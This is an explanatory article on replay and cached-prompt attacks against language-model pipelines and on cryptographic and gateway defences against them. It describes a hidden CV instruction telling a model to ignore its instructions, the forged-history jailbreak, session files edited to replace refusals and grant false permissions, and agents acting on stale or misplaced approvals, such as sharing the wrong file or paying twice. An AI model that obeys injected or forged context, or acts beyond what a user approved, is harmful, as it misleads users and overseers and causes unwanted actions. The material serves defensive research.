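# Replay and cached-prompt attacks on language model pipelines, and provenance tagging as a defence

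## How language model pipelines store and reuse text

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software around the model, called the pipeline, provides any continuity that a chatbot or an agent has. An agent is a program in which the model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending an email. The pipeline assembles the model's input (the prompt), runs the tools that the model calls, and stores the results. Much of this stored text goes back into later prompts, including earlier turns of a conversation, the output of old tool calls, documents, notes that an agent saved, and sometimes complete answers.

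Attackers can exploit this reuse in two ways. In a replay attack, which network engineers have dealt with for decades, they take real material from the past and have the pipeline present it where it no longer applies. They can also get malicious text into storage and wait for the pipeline to load it again, by which time it looks like the pipeline's own material. Provenance tagging aims to defend against both by attaching a record of author, source and date to each piece of text. How much this protects the pipeline depends on what the record proves about the text.

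### One request from start to finish

When a customer asks a shop's customer-service agent to cancel an order, the pipeline puts the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the conversation so far before her message. It also adds passages, perhaps from the returns policy, that it finds in a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents), and notes from agent memory, which holds what the agent saved in earlier sessions. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that in this case asks to look up the order. The pipeline runs the lookup, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. A cancellation may take several such rounds, and in the simplest design each round's prompt repeats everything from the earlier rounds.

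Programmers represent a model's input as a list of messages, each with a role label such as system, user or tool. Several programs may edit the list before it reaches the model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing the traffic between clients and hosted models, mentions middleware that fills in defaults, rewrites prompts, injects policy instructions, and redacts or repackages the output. The serving software then flattens the list into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, with special tokens marking where one message stops and the next begins. The model predicts each next token from all the tokens before it, including these markers. Training has taught it to treat text after a system marker differently from text after a tool marker, but this is a learned tendency that no component enforces. An order therefore differs from a quotation of an order only in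 its formatting and in how the model has learned to interpret that formatting.

Prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction, exploits this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. This variant is usually called indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the system and only writes text that the system will later read.

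The post's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model takes instructions and data as a single sequence with no enforced boundary between them. Detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text all try to add this boundary to a technology that lacks it, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. That forecast is an engineer's judgement and could be wrong, but the lack of an enforced boundary is a fact about how these models take their input.

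The post also repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no access to tools that the stranger may not use. Applying the rule requires a record of who wrote each piece of text in the prompt. This is easy to keep for a message that has just arrived, but it may be missing for text that has been stored for a week and perhaps summarised by the model.

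### Where text outlives the request

Language model pipelines store a lot of text. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, the artifacts of a single run include its instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, intermediate claims, messages between agents and final responses. A pipeline may keep any of these. The common storage locations differ in what goes into them, what triggers the next reading, and who can influence the content.

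| Place | What the pipeline writes | When it reads it again | Who can influence the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | User messages, model replies, tool calls and results | At every further turn | The user; authors of any text that a tool or search brought in; the client program, if it keeps the history and sends it along |
| Tool-result queue | Results that wait for a task to consume them | When a worker takes the next item or retries after a failure | The tool's operator; authors of the data behind the tool; anyone who can disturb the routing |
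| Checkpoint | A snapshot of a task's state, with the results so far | When the task resumes after a pause or crash | Anyone who influenced the task before the snapshot; anyone with write access to the snapshots |
| Semantic cache | Past questions with their answers | When a new question is similar enough to an old one | Any user whose questions fill the cache |
| Prefix cache | The model's internal computations for the opening stretch of a prompt | When a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens | Anyone who sends prompts to the same cache, though only by creating entries |
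| Retrieval store | Documents, usually cut into passages | When a search matches a passage | Authors of the documents, who may be staff, customers or strangers on the web |
| Agent memory | Notes, facts and records of past tasks | In later sessions | The user; indirectly, the author of anything the agent read before it wrote the note |

Prefix caches and semantic caches behave very differently despite their similar names. A prefix cache saves the model from repeating a calculation on exactly the same tokens and, if it works as designed, adds no new text to the prompt. A semantic cache returns an old answer when a new question resembles an earlier one. The model never runs, so any safeguards it might have applied to the new question are bypassed.

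The problem in most of the other places is that the pipeline reads text back as a routine operation and checks it, if at all, only when it first arrives. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes how cached content can re-enter processing without being evaluated again, so that untrusted data may take effect long after it arrived. Schwarz calls the general condition trust inheritance, meaning that a later component accepts what an earlier one passes on without checking it. The point about caches comes from the background section of a preprint and relies on other people's work, so it identifies a pathway but does not measure how often attackers succeed with it. The customer-service agent shows trust inheritance when it copies a suspect sentence from a stranger's email into a note and a later session loads that sentence as something the agent itself wrote.

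Records that would let a pipeline detect this are rare. Wang and colleagues found few reports of stored traces with any protection against tampering. They found the works they reviewed by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed exceptions.

### Genuine text in the wrong place, malicious text in a trusted one

The classic example of a replay attack is a payment order sent twice. Syverson's *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (1994) illustrates it with two characters, Ann and Eve. Ann signs a request to move money from one account to another and sends it to a machine that checks signatures and makes transfers. Eve can't forge Ann's signature, so she copies the signed request in transit and sends the copy later. The signature is still valid, so the machine transfers the money again.

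An attacker can replay a message without understanding it. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, describes an attacker who captures an encrypted credit card purchase and resends it without being able to read it. Microsoft similarly warns web service developers that messages passing through untrusted intermediaries can be replayed even when they are encrypted and carry proof of the sender's identity.

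The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of a replay attack, all involving impersonation or unauthorised access through captured messages. Syverson defines it more broadly, as any capture of a message, or part of one, for later use. The broader definition suits language model pipelines better because their queues and stores hold mostly tool results and answers, and few passwords.

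Syverson's paper also explains why no single countermeasure covers every replay. It sorts attacks by whether the old message comes from a past run of the protocol, a parallel run, or an earlier step of the current run. Checking a message's age catches only copies from past runs. Tying each message to one run also catches copies from parallel runs, but misses those from the current run. The same cases arise with agents. A tool result from another task running at the same time passes any age check, and a result from earlier in the same task, before the customer changed her order, still has the right task number.

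In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack on agents. They move real, unmodified tool results into tasks where the results don't belong, through a durable event store, a queue, or a saved session. They present these as controlled versions of common paths and do not claim to have found a vulnerability in any particular framework. Their threat model treats an attacker and a faulty component as equivalent, since a crash at the wrong moment can also misdeliver a result. Replay is hard for existing defences to catch because the text itself isn't malicious, so a filter that scans for suspicious instructions will correctly pass it.

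In the other family of attacks, the text is malicious from the beginning, and storing it delays its effect and makes it seem more trustworthy. Someone plants an instruction in a document, a cached answer or an agent's notes (the last is called memory poisoning), and the pipeline retrieves it in a later request. This is delayed prompt injection. By the time the instruction takes effect, the web page or email that carried it may be gone, and the user whose session it affects may never have seen it. A filter could in principle detect the instruction, but this is difficult because the text now comes from a source inside the system.

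"Cached-prompt attack" has no settled meaning. Here it means any attack in either family that works through stored prompts or stored answers.

### What cryptography can check

Most proposals for protecting stored text borrow tools that protocol designers have long used against forgery and replay. Several use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value and makes it infeasible to find a second text with the same value.

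A message authentication code is a short check value that the sender computes from the text and a secret key shared with the recipient. The recipient repeats the computation, and a match shows that some holder of the key made the code and that the text has not changed since. A match can't show which holder made the code, because anyone who can check a code can also make one.

Digital signatures remove that ambiguity by using a pair of keys. The signer makes the value with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Rescorla and Korver warn that a thief may have taken the private key, and that someone may trick the signer into signing a message it did not intend to sign. The second risk seems a real worry for a pipeline that signs whatever notes its model produces.

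A nonce is a value meant to be used only once. The client puts a new random value in its request and expects the same value in the reply, so it can recognise an old reply by its old nonce. This works only if someone compares the values or keeps track of which ones have already appeared, so Guan treats the nonce in AEX as support for replay detection that still needs a policy on the recipient's side.

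A hash chain protects the order and number of items in a series. Each new value covers the current item and the value before it,

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ hᵢ),

where H is the hash function, hᵢ the hash of item i, and ‖ means that the two values stand one after the other. Anyone who knows the correct final value can detect a changed, missing, extra or misplaced item. Guan uses such a chain for answers that arrive in pieces and derives its starting value c₀ from the request, which ties the answer to the question as well.

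A Merkle log stores hashes in a tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single root hash remains. About twenty hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in a log of a million. A similarly short proof shows that a newer root extends an older one, so anyone who kept the old root can detect whether the operator has rewritten past entries.

Ordinary code performs all these checks before the text enters the prompt, and none of them changes how the model processes text. If the pipeline adds a tag to the prompt with the outcome of a check, the tag is more input that may influence the model's output. According to Guan, a signature in AEX shows only that a particular issuer vouched for a particular pairing of request and output. It does not establish whether the output is true, whether the provider added a hidden prompt or which model produced the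 output, and a dishonest issuer can sign a false pairing.

### Four questions for any stored text

Before a pipeline lets a piece of stored text influence an action, it needs answers to four questions:

1. Is the text unaltered?
2. Who wrote it?
3. Is it current, in the sense that it belongs to the present task and state?
4. May its source give this order?

In Rescorla and Korver's terms, data integrity concerns whether text has been altered, and data origin authentication concerns who wrote it. They distinguish both from authorisation, which concerns what a party may do once its identity is known, and note that people sometimes confuse authorisation with these properties.

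Integrity and authorship are facts about the text itself, so the pipeline can establish them when it stores the text, and a signature can keep them verifiable for years. Currency and authority depend on how someone now wants to use the text. Zhi and colleagues express this dependence for currency with a function B(r, C), which equals 1 if the result r properly belongs to the context C and 0 otherwise. The same r can score 1 in one context and 0 in another, so checking r alone cannot determine the value.

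In their example, one task looks up order 1837 at a shop. The result then reaches a separate task in which the agent is supposed to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels 1837 instead. Suppose, as an addition to the example, that the shop's order service had signed the result. The pipeline would find the signature valid, because the order service did write the result and nobody has altered it. The agent would still cancel the wrong order, because the signature is equally valid in both tasks. Whether the result is current depends on the task that uses it, and this task was about another order. The signature also does not give the order service the right to have an order cancelled. The service reports on orders, but the customer decides which to cancel, and had asked for 2941.

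## Forged and replayed conversation history

Many providers offer their models through a stateless interface, in which the server keeps no record of a conversation between requests. OpenAI's developer guide describes text generation requests as independent and stateless, and tells developers to resend the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic also calls its interfaces stateless. The design scales well because any server can handle any request and the provider doesn't have to store conversations. It also suits programs that trim their own history to save space.

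The server gets the model's earlier replies from the client. A reply the model produced a minute ago and one the client made up both arrive as text with the same "assistant" label, so a server that receives only a plain history cannot tell them apart.

### An invented past

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, March 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack. It is a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to produce material that its training should make it refuse. The attacker submits a history in which the model has apparently already agreed to discuss a forbidden subject, and the model tends to continue as if it had agreed. Unlike many jailbreaks, this attack doesn't require a long search for wording that works.

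Russinovich and Salem, of Microsoft, tried the attack on 18 models with 11 forbidden tasks. They made five attempts per task, checked the outputs by hand and counted a task as a success if any attempt worked. The attack worked for at least some tasks on 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama 3.1, Qwen, Yi, Phi and DeepSeek. It failed on five of the 11 tasks with OpenAI's o1 and on all of them with the two Llama 2 models.

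Counting the best of five attempts favours the attacker, although most tasks succeeded on the first. A more serious weakness is that the paper does not report how often the same models complied without the forged history, so it's hard to know how much the forgery contributed. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may react differently.

Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a blog post about the same work, states that services that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are not susceptible. The claim is based on how the services are designed, since the published results cover neither of them, but it seems right. A ChatGPT user can still paste an invented dialogue into a message, but the model receives it labelled as the user's text.

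### What a signature on the history has to cover

One remedy for forged history is to store conversations on the server. The client sends only its new message and a conversation identifier, and the server loads the rest. Russinovich and Salem point out that storing every user's history is expensive, and they suggest signed history as a cheaper alternative. The provider attaches a check value to the history it sends out and verifies that value when the client returns the history. A message authentication code is enough, because the provider both creates and checks the value.

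Neither remedy works for a model that users run on their own machines, because they control the whole input. Russinovich and Salem think the model itself would have to be rebuilt to reject unsigned history.

They do not specify exactly what each signature should cover, and the protection depends on it. Suppose that a shop's refund agent keeps its history in the customer's browser, and that it has given a customer three replies:

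- m₁: "Your parcel has arrived, so I can refund you."
- m₂: "The parcel was empty, so I can't refund you."
- m₃: "I have passed your complaint to the returns team."

If the provider signs each reply separately, σᵢ = Sign(k, mᵢ) with a secret key k, a dishonest customer can't forge an approval. But he can delete an unfavourable reply m₂, move the approval m₁ after it, or replace m₂ with a favourable reply from a conversation about another order. Every signature remains valid because each covers only one reply. He can also rewrite his own questions, so that a signed "yes" appears to answer a question the model never received.

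The provider can prevent all of this by signing the whole prefix, meaning everything in the conversation up to and including the new reply:

σᵢ = Sign(k, s ‖ i ‖ p ‖ u₁ ‖ m₁ ‖ … ‖ uᵢ ‖ mᵢ).

Here s is a session identifier, i the turn number, p the system prompt and u₁ to uᵢ the user's messages. If the customer deletes m₂, the text that σ₃ covers changes and the check fails. The same happens if he reorders the replies or inserts one from elsewhere. Without the session identifier, the continuation of one conversation would also pass the check in another that begins with identical words. The server should also check that the session belongs to the account making the request.

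The customer can still send the conversation as it stood after m₁, together with the genuine σ₁. The check passes because this is an unaltered copy of an earlier state. An expiry time limits how long the copy works, but staff may discover the empty parcel within minutes, before the copy expires. To detect reliably that the session has moved on, the server has to store something for each session, such as the number of the latest turn or a nonce that the next request uses up. This is much less data than the full conversation, but the service is no longer stateless. It also has to make an exception for honest users who go back to an earlier question and continue differently from there.

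### What providers protect now

Providers already protect one part of the history this way, the reasoning that a model generates before its visible answer. They want to hide it from customers, but a stateless server needs it back with the next request. So they encrypt it, and the client stores and returns text that it can't read.

OpenAI returns such blocks by default. Developers who don't want to manage the history themselves can use its Conversations API, which manages state automatically, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted value for Gemini, and a Gemini 3 request fails if the value is missing during a tool call. But Google validates only the tool calls of the current turn, and when the model makes several calls at once, only the first carries a signature.

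In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested how OpenAI and Anthropic handle returned blocks. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) reports that altered blocks always caused an error, but that he could replay unaltered ones later in the same session, in another session and even from another account. Most replays had no visible effect on the model's answers, but in one trial a number from the reasoning in one session appeared in a new session on a different account, although nobody had asked for it. The protection had the same weakness as the separately signed replies in the refund example. It proved that a block was genuine but did not tie it to its original place in a conversation.

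Green infers that each provider probably uses a single key for all customers. He also warns developers of chat applications that a user who can insert structured data into the message list may be able to insert reasoning blocks. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in the replays. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from July 2026 in which encrypted blocks were interchangeable across sessions, users and many models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

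Anthropic now ties the blocks to their context on its newest models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites distillation as the reason, in which someone trains a model on another model's output without permission. The rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On some of these models, only the account that created a block or a linked account can use it.

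According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the server checks that the system prompt, the tools and every message before the block are unchanged. Each block also records the one before it, so a client can't remove one from the middle. If the check fails, the server rejects the request, or drops the affected blocks if the developer has chosen that option.

This comes close to the whole-prefix signature, but it protects only the reasoning, not the whole conversation. If a history contains no reasoning blocks, there is nothing to check. The documentation recommends that developers shorten a long conversation by replacing it with a summary and leaving out all the old blocks. By the same rules, an invented history made only of visible text should also pass. So should a conversation cut back to an earlier point, because deleting messages invalidates only the blocks that come after them. These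 gaps may not matter much for preventing distillation, but they matter to a developer who assumes that a signature in the history means the provider has verified all of it.

### Replies altered on the way back

The client, so far the dishonest party, can also be the victim if someone between it and the provider changes the model's reply. Many users send their traffic through a relay, a third-party service that forwards requests to several providers, often because it is cheaper or available in more countries. The relay has to decrypt each message to forward it, so encrypting the connections on either side does not stop it from changing the contents. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 such services, nine of which injected code into responses.

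Luo and colleagues ran their own relay, which changed the model's code edits before a coding agent applied them. On real bugs from Django, a web framework, the altered code failed a hidden security test in 69% of 60 runs, compared with 10.5% for unaltered code. About half of the altered patches passed the project's public tests, compared with roughly 60% of the unaltered ones. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted weakness.

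High rates are to be expected when the attacker writes the code that the agent runs. It is more worrying that the usual defences missed most of the changes. The best content filter, set to allow 5% false alarms, caught 30% of the changes in the exercises and 9% in Django. The altered code was valid and looked plausible, and the filters could not check whether the model had written it.

The defence that Luo and colleagues propose, sign-c, has the provider sign the parts of a response that lead to actions. The signature covers

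b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the tool calls with their arguments and order. The function κ converts the request and the calls into a standard form before hashing, because relays often reorder fields or change spacing without any ill intent, and a signature over the raw text would then fail. A small program beside the agent recomputes b and blocks the tool call if anything differs. Since b contains the session and the turn, it also catches a genuine tool call that the relay has saved and sends again later. The program obtains the provider's key through a channel that the relay does not control, and it expects a signature on every response, so the relay can't simply remove one.

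In the tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered coding responses and none of the 694 legitimate ones from another benchmark. It added about 3 milliseconds to responses that took a median of nearly 18 seconds. Some legitimate responses had reordered fields or changed spacing, but none had been reassembled from a stream or translated between providers' formats, where false rejections seem more likely. A provider would also have to adopt the scheme, which the researchers tested on their own gateway.

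The signature does not cover ordinary prose, so a relay can still change what the model appears to have told the user. The client then saves the altered reply as an assistant turn and sends it back with the next request, so the model receives a forged history.

The signature in Guan's AEX covers the complete response, including the prose. Intermediaries the client trusts may still change a request or a response, but they must sign a receipt for each change, and the client treats any difference without a receipt as tampering. A client can also require a signature, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

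Nonces are optional in AEX. Without one, two identical requests have the same hash, so an intermediary could answer today's question about a stock level with last week's signed answer, and the request hash would still match. Guan also recommends nonces for privacy, because someone who sees the hash of a short request may be able to guess the request by hashing likely candidates.

The evidence for AEX is weaker than for sign-c. Guan measured a prototype on a single computer, with a simulator in place of a language model. AEX also doesn't protect against the Context Compliance Attack. If a client sends an invented history as part of its request, the issuer still signs a correct statement that this request received this answer.

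### Saved sessions of coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save each session to a file so that the user can resume it later. The file contains prompts, replies, tool calls and reasoning, and the agent treats it as an accurate record when it resumes. *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* (Figueroa and Eddings, 2026) presents a tool that replaces refusals in such a file with compliant answers while keeping the format valid. This is the Context Compliance Attack applied to a saved file, and it can be carried out by the user or by anyone else who gains write access to the file.

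Figueroa and Eddings also built converters between the two agents' formats and found that conversion removes a file's markers of origin. After conversion, the record of a session that ran under strict approval rules can show that it needed no approvals and had full access to the machine. They claim that whoever resumes a manipulated session inherits the false permissions, but they do not report testing whether the agent's software enforces the changed setting or the setting is only text in the model's context. The edit removes a real barrier if the software enforces the setting, but otherwise only makes the model more likely to attempt restricted actions.

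Their post counts 138 manipulation attempts in 918 Claude Code sessions but gives no success rate for edited files. Some attempts failed because the model recognised in its reasoning that the inserted replies were unlike its own writing. This check is useful but unreliable, since an attacker can imitate the model's style.

Figueroa and Eddings recommend hashes that reveal tampering, signatures on session files, and a record of where each piece of context came from. A plain hash stored next to the file won't help, because whoever edits the file can compute a new one. The hash or signature must be made with a key that the editor doesn't have. It is difficult to keep a key from someone who controls the computer it is stored on, so the provider is probably the better signer. Even then, someone could restore a genuine session file from last month. Its signature would be valid, and the agent would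 resume with last month's tool results and approvals.

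## Replayed tool results and reused authorisations

An agent that resumes from an old session file works with old tool results and old approvals. The same can happen without a session file if a queue, cache or recovery routine delivers a result or approval late or to the wrong task. Old results misinform the agent about the state of the world, and old approvals may let it repeat an action or take one that nobody approved.

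### Real results in the wrong task

The agent that cancelled order 1837 instead of order 2941 had received a correct report about the wrong order. Zhi and colleagues call this failure tool-result misbinding. Their benchmark, ReplayBench, measures how often such a result leads an agent to take the wrong action. It has 19 scenarios in areas such as email, banking, prescriptions, payroll and software releases, each with simulated tools and stored data that a program can inspect afterwards.

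In every test, a source task first runs normally and produces a real result from its own tool call. The benchmark saves this result unchanged and delivers it to an agent in the target task, at the moment when that agent expects a tool result. The tests cover four ways in which a result can be out of place. The file-sharing scenario has an example of each:

| Failure template | Example |
|---|---|
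| Wrong object | An approval to share one report reaches a task about another report |
| Stale context | An approval arrives after someone has revoked it |
| Duplicate effect | The agent has already shared the report, and the same approval arrives again |
| Wrong order | An approval arrives after a later step, such as a cancellation |

All three delivery routes (event store, queue and saved session) end at the same point in the agent's loop. In a comparison with GPT-5.5, they all led to error rates between 70% and 100%.

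For each trial, the benchmark records whether the result reached the agent, whether the agent generated a wrong action, whether the software that executes tool calls accepted the action, and whether the stored data ended up wrong. The final-state error rate, the share of trials that end with wrong data, is this study's attack success rate.

Zhi and colleagues ran the wrong-object template in seven scenarios with eight models and three agent frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents. The mean final-state error rate was 64.9%, and in 64 of the 168 combinations every trial ended in an error. Error rates varied far more between models than between frameworks. Mean rates for the models ranged from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while those for the frameworks were all between 60% and 69%.

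The errors arose in the models' decisions. The misplaced result reached the agent in nearly every trial, and the executing software allowed almost every wrong action because it did not check whether a result belonged to the task. The rates therefore apply to pipelines that leave this check entirely to the model.

They may also overstate the danger for ordinary requests. Zhi and colleagues print the user's instruction for one email case. It tells the agent to verify attachment B, but allows it to act on any object the session already shows as approved if the verification is still in progress. This permission makes it more likely that an agent will mistakenly send attachment A. The wording doesn't force the error, since Claude Opus 5 almost never made it, presumably under the same instructions. But developers would learn more about their own agents from a test without that permission.

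A second headline figure, a mean error rate of 98.9% "across the full benchmark", covers only GPT-5.5 with the LlamaIndex framework, in 228 combinations of scenario, template and delivery route. It is not an average over all eight models. The wrong-object template had a mean error rate of 95.4% in this run. With the other three templates, every combination reached 100%.

The file-sharing scenario provides better evidence that those three templates are harder for models in general. Zhi and colleagues tried them there with all eight models and all three frameworks, and 21 or 22 of the 24 combinations reached 100% for each template. Qwen3.8-Max never shared the wrong file, but it failed every time the approval was for the right file and was out of date, already used or out of order. A model can notice a wrong file name by reading the result, but it can't tell from the result alone that someone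 has since revoked the approval.

### Telling the model that a result is old

One remedy is to add the missing information to the text. Zhi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 in the file-sharing scenario by attaching fields for the result's age, a logical epoch and a version number for the state it described. The fields made no difference for fresh results or those of intermediate age, but they reduced the error rate for very old results from 100% to 60%.

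An explicit notice that the earlier authorisation had been revoked worked better, reducing the rate to 20%. A change in the file's state had no effect, even in a run that included a general note about the change. The model apparently needed to be told what the change meant for the approval, and even then it sometimes shared the file without mentioning the revocation. Each condition seems to have had ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

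Training against prompt injection doesn't solve the problem either. Zhi and colleagues compared replay with an injection that used the same misplaced result and added a field containing an instruction to act on the wrong object. The file-sharing results below come from LlamaIndex, and the mean rates cover all seven scenarios and three frameworks.

| Model | Mean error rate, wrong-object replay | File sharing, replay | File sharing, injection |
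|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% | 90% | No valid runs |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% | 20% | Not in the comparison |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows most clearly that a model may resist injected orders and still act on a real result from the wrong task. In an email case, it received a misplaced approval along with an injected order. It recognised the order, rejected it and sent nothing. When it received the same approval without the order, it sent the wrong attachment. The crude order seems to have made the model more cautious. A subtler injection might have worked better, so the comparison doesn't establish which attack is more effective.

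### Checks at the tool gateway

The defences in the study work at the tool gateway, the component that tool calls and their results pass through, and do not change the prompt.

With call-ID binding, the gateway gives each tool call an identifier and delivers a result only if its identifier matches that of a pending call in the current task. The identifier works like the nonce in a signed response. A result from another task carries the wrong identifier, so the model never receives it.

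With one-shot tickets, the model can still read a replayed result, but every action that changes data needs an unused ticket from the current session. The replayed result comes with a ticket that belongs to another session or that the agent has already spent, so the gateway blocks the action.

World-state epochs also block replays at the point of action. The gateway keeps a counter, the epoch, for each object and raises it after a relevant event, such as a revocation, a completed action or a cancellation. Each result carries the epoch at which the tool produced it. For example, if someone revokes the approval for a report and its epoch rises from 4 to 5, the gateway refuses any action that relies on a result from epoch 4. This rule alone should still let through a replayed approval for a different, unchanged report. The defence stopped those replays too, so the implementation presumably has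 more checks than the description includes.

A simpler check, object-ID binding, compares only the object ID in the result with that of the current task. It stopped wrong-object replays but failed on duplicates. If the agent has already shared a report and the same approval arrives again, the IDs match and the agent shares the report a second time. The check also let through every attack with stale or out-of-order approvals.

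The three stronger defences reduced the final-state error rate to zero in every test, and the agent could still complete a legitimate action afterwards in every valid trial. But Zhi and colleagues tested them with one model, one framework and two scenarios, and only the file-sharing scenario covered all four templates. They left out trials in which the recovery phase did not complete, which may make the result look better than it is. They also requested only one fresh action per trial after the replay. A busy system with parallel tasks and legitimate retries would be a harder test of false refusals.

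The choice between the defences also depends on when the context changes. Suppose an approval arrives under the right call identifier, but the owner revokes it before the agent acts. Call-ID binding would still accept the approval, because it did answer the agent's call. An epoch check at the moment of action would detect the revocation if it went through a system that raises the gateway's epoch counter, but not if the owner revoked access in some other program that leaves the counter unchanged.

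### Two faults in released software

Tool results sometimes reach the wrong place even without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite two software faults as early evidence, and one of these faults also shows how call identifiers can fail.

A fault in the TypeScript development kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, could cause a server to send one client's result to another, according to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026). The kit's clients numbered their messages from 0, so two clients could easily use the same number at the same time. Some servers handled several clients through one shared connection object, which recorded which client was waiting for the reply to each message number. When a second client sent a message with a number already in use, its entry replaced the first client's, and the server sent the first client's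 result to the second client.

The second client would have accepted the reply's number because it was waiting for a reply with that number. A call identifier ties a result to a call only if no other client uses the same identifier. Using random identifiers, or also checking the client and session, would avoid the clash.

The fault, CVE-2026-25536, affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates its severity as high, at 7.1. It occurred only when several clients were active at once and the server reused its connection objects, most commonly in a stateless setup. Servers that created new objects for each request and single-user programs were safe. Version 1.26.0 blocks unsafe reuse of the objects with an error.

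The problem also affected other software that relied on the kit. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) warns that in one such package, mcp-handler, simultaneous requests from different clients could share authentication details as well as tool results.

The second fault concerns LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of a widely used agent framework. LangGraph gives each conversation its own thread and saves checkpoints for it. A March 2026 report, cited by Zhi and colleagues, describes a production system where one shared agent object served several conversations at once. Checkpoint data from one thread contaminated another and affected later tool calls. One report isn't enough to establish how common this is, but it describes the same situation ReplayBench creates deliberately.

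### One confirmation, two payments

Single-use tickets are safe only if the issuer doesn't give out a second ticket for the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can get a second ticket without breaking any rule about tickets.

A user confirms a single transfer of $500. The pipeline issues a single-use token z₁, the agent presents it, and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's acknowledgement gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it asks to make the transfer again. The issuer has a record only that z₁ was used, and it responds to the new request by issuing a new token z₂. The bank accepts z₂ and transfers another $500.

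The agent used each token once, but it used the user's confirmation twice. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. To prevent it, the issuer has to keep a record of the authorisation itself, which they define as

α = (σ, e, b).

Here σ is the action, e the event in which the user confirmed it, and b the budget, the number of times the agent may carry it out. The action includes the user, the operation, all its arguments and the resource it affects. In the example, z₁ and z₂ both stand for the same α with a budget of 1, so the second transfer exceeds the budget.

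α does not include the session, the task or the program that executes the call. These can restrict where an agent may use an authorisation, but changing any of them doesn't create a new one. If it did, an agent could get permission for another $500 just by restarting. Once used, a payment approval must remain invalid in every later session, whereas a signed reply should count only in its own session.

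If the user wants to send another $500 to the same person, she confirms again, and the new confirmation event allows a new transfer. The scheme must therefore count repeated requests from the same confirmation window as one event, or a single click could trigger two transfers. No ledger can remove the risk that an agent loses an acknowledgement and shows the user a new window, and that she clicks "yes" because she thinks the first transfer failed.

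### From Issued to Committed

CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, stores each authorisation in a ledger, a database that survives crashes. A separate check must already have decided that the action is allowed. Each permitted use then goes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The ledger creates a record for the action and the confirmation event. If one already exists, it returns that record and adds nothing to the budget.
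2. **Prepared.** Just before the tool call, the ledger moves the use from Issued to Prepared in a single indivisible step. If two workers try this at the same moment, only one succeeds.
3. **Committed.** The tool returns a receipt, and the ledger marks the use as complete.

The ledger also creates an idempotency key when it prepares a use. A client sends such a key with a request so that the service can recognise a repeated request and return the original result instead of acting again. CapLease computes the key as

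k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool),

where ν identifies the ledger record, j the particular use within the budget, and "tool" the tool that the agent calls. Every retry of the same use therefore has the same key.

In the $500 example, the ledger moves the transfer to Prepared and the bank receives the request with key k. The bank pays, but its reply is lost. When the agent requests the transfer again, the ledger finds the existing Prepared record and creates no new authorisation. The recovery routine resends the transfer with the same k, and the bank returns the result of the first payment. The ledger can then mark the transfer as Committed.

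The ledger needs a Prepared state, meaning that the call may or may not have happened, because the ledger and the bank can't update their records in one indivisible step. If the ledger recorded a payment only after the bank made it, a crash in between would leave the ledger with no trace of it. If the ledger marked the payment as complete beforehand, a crash could leave the payment unmade, with no way to retry it.

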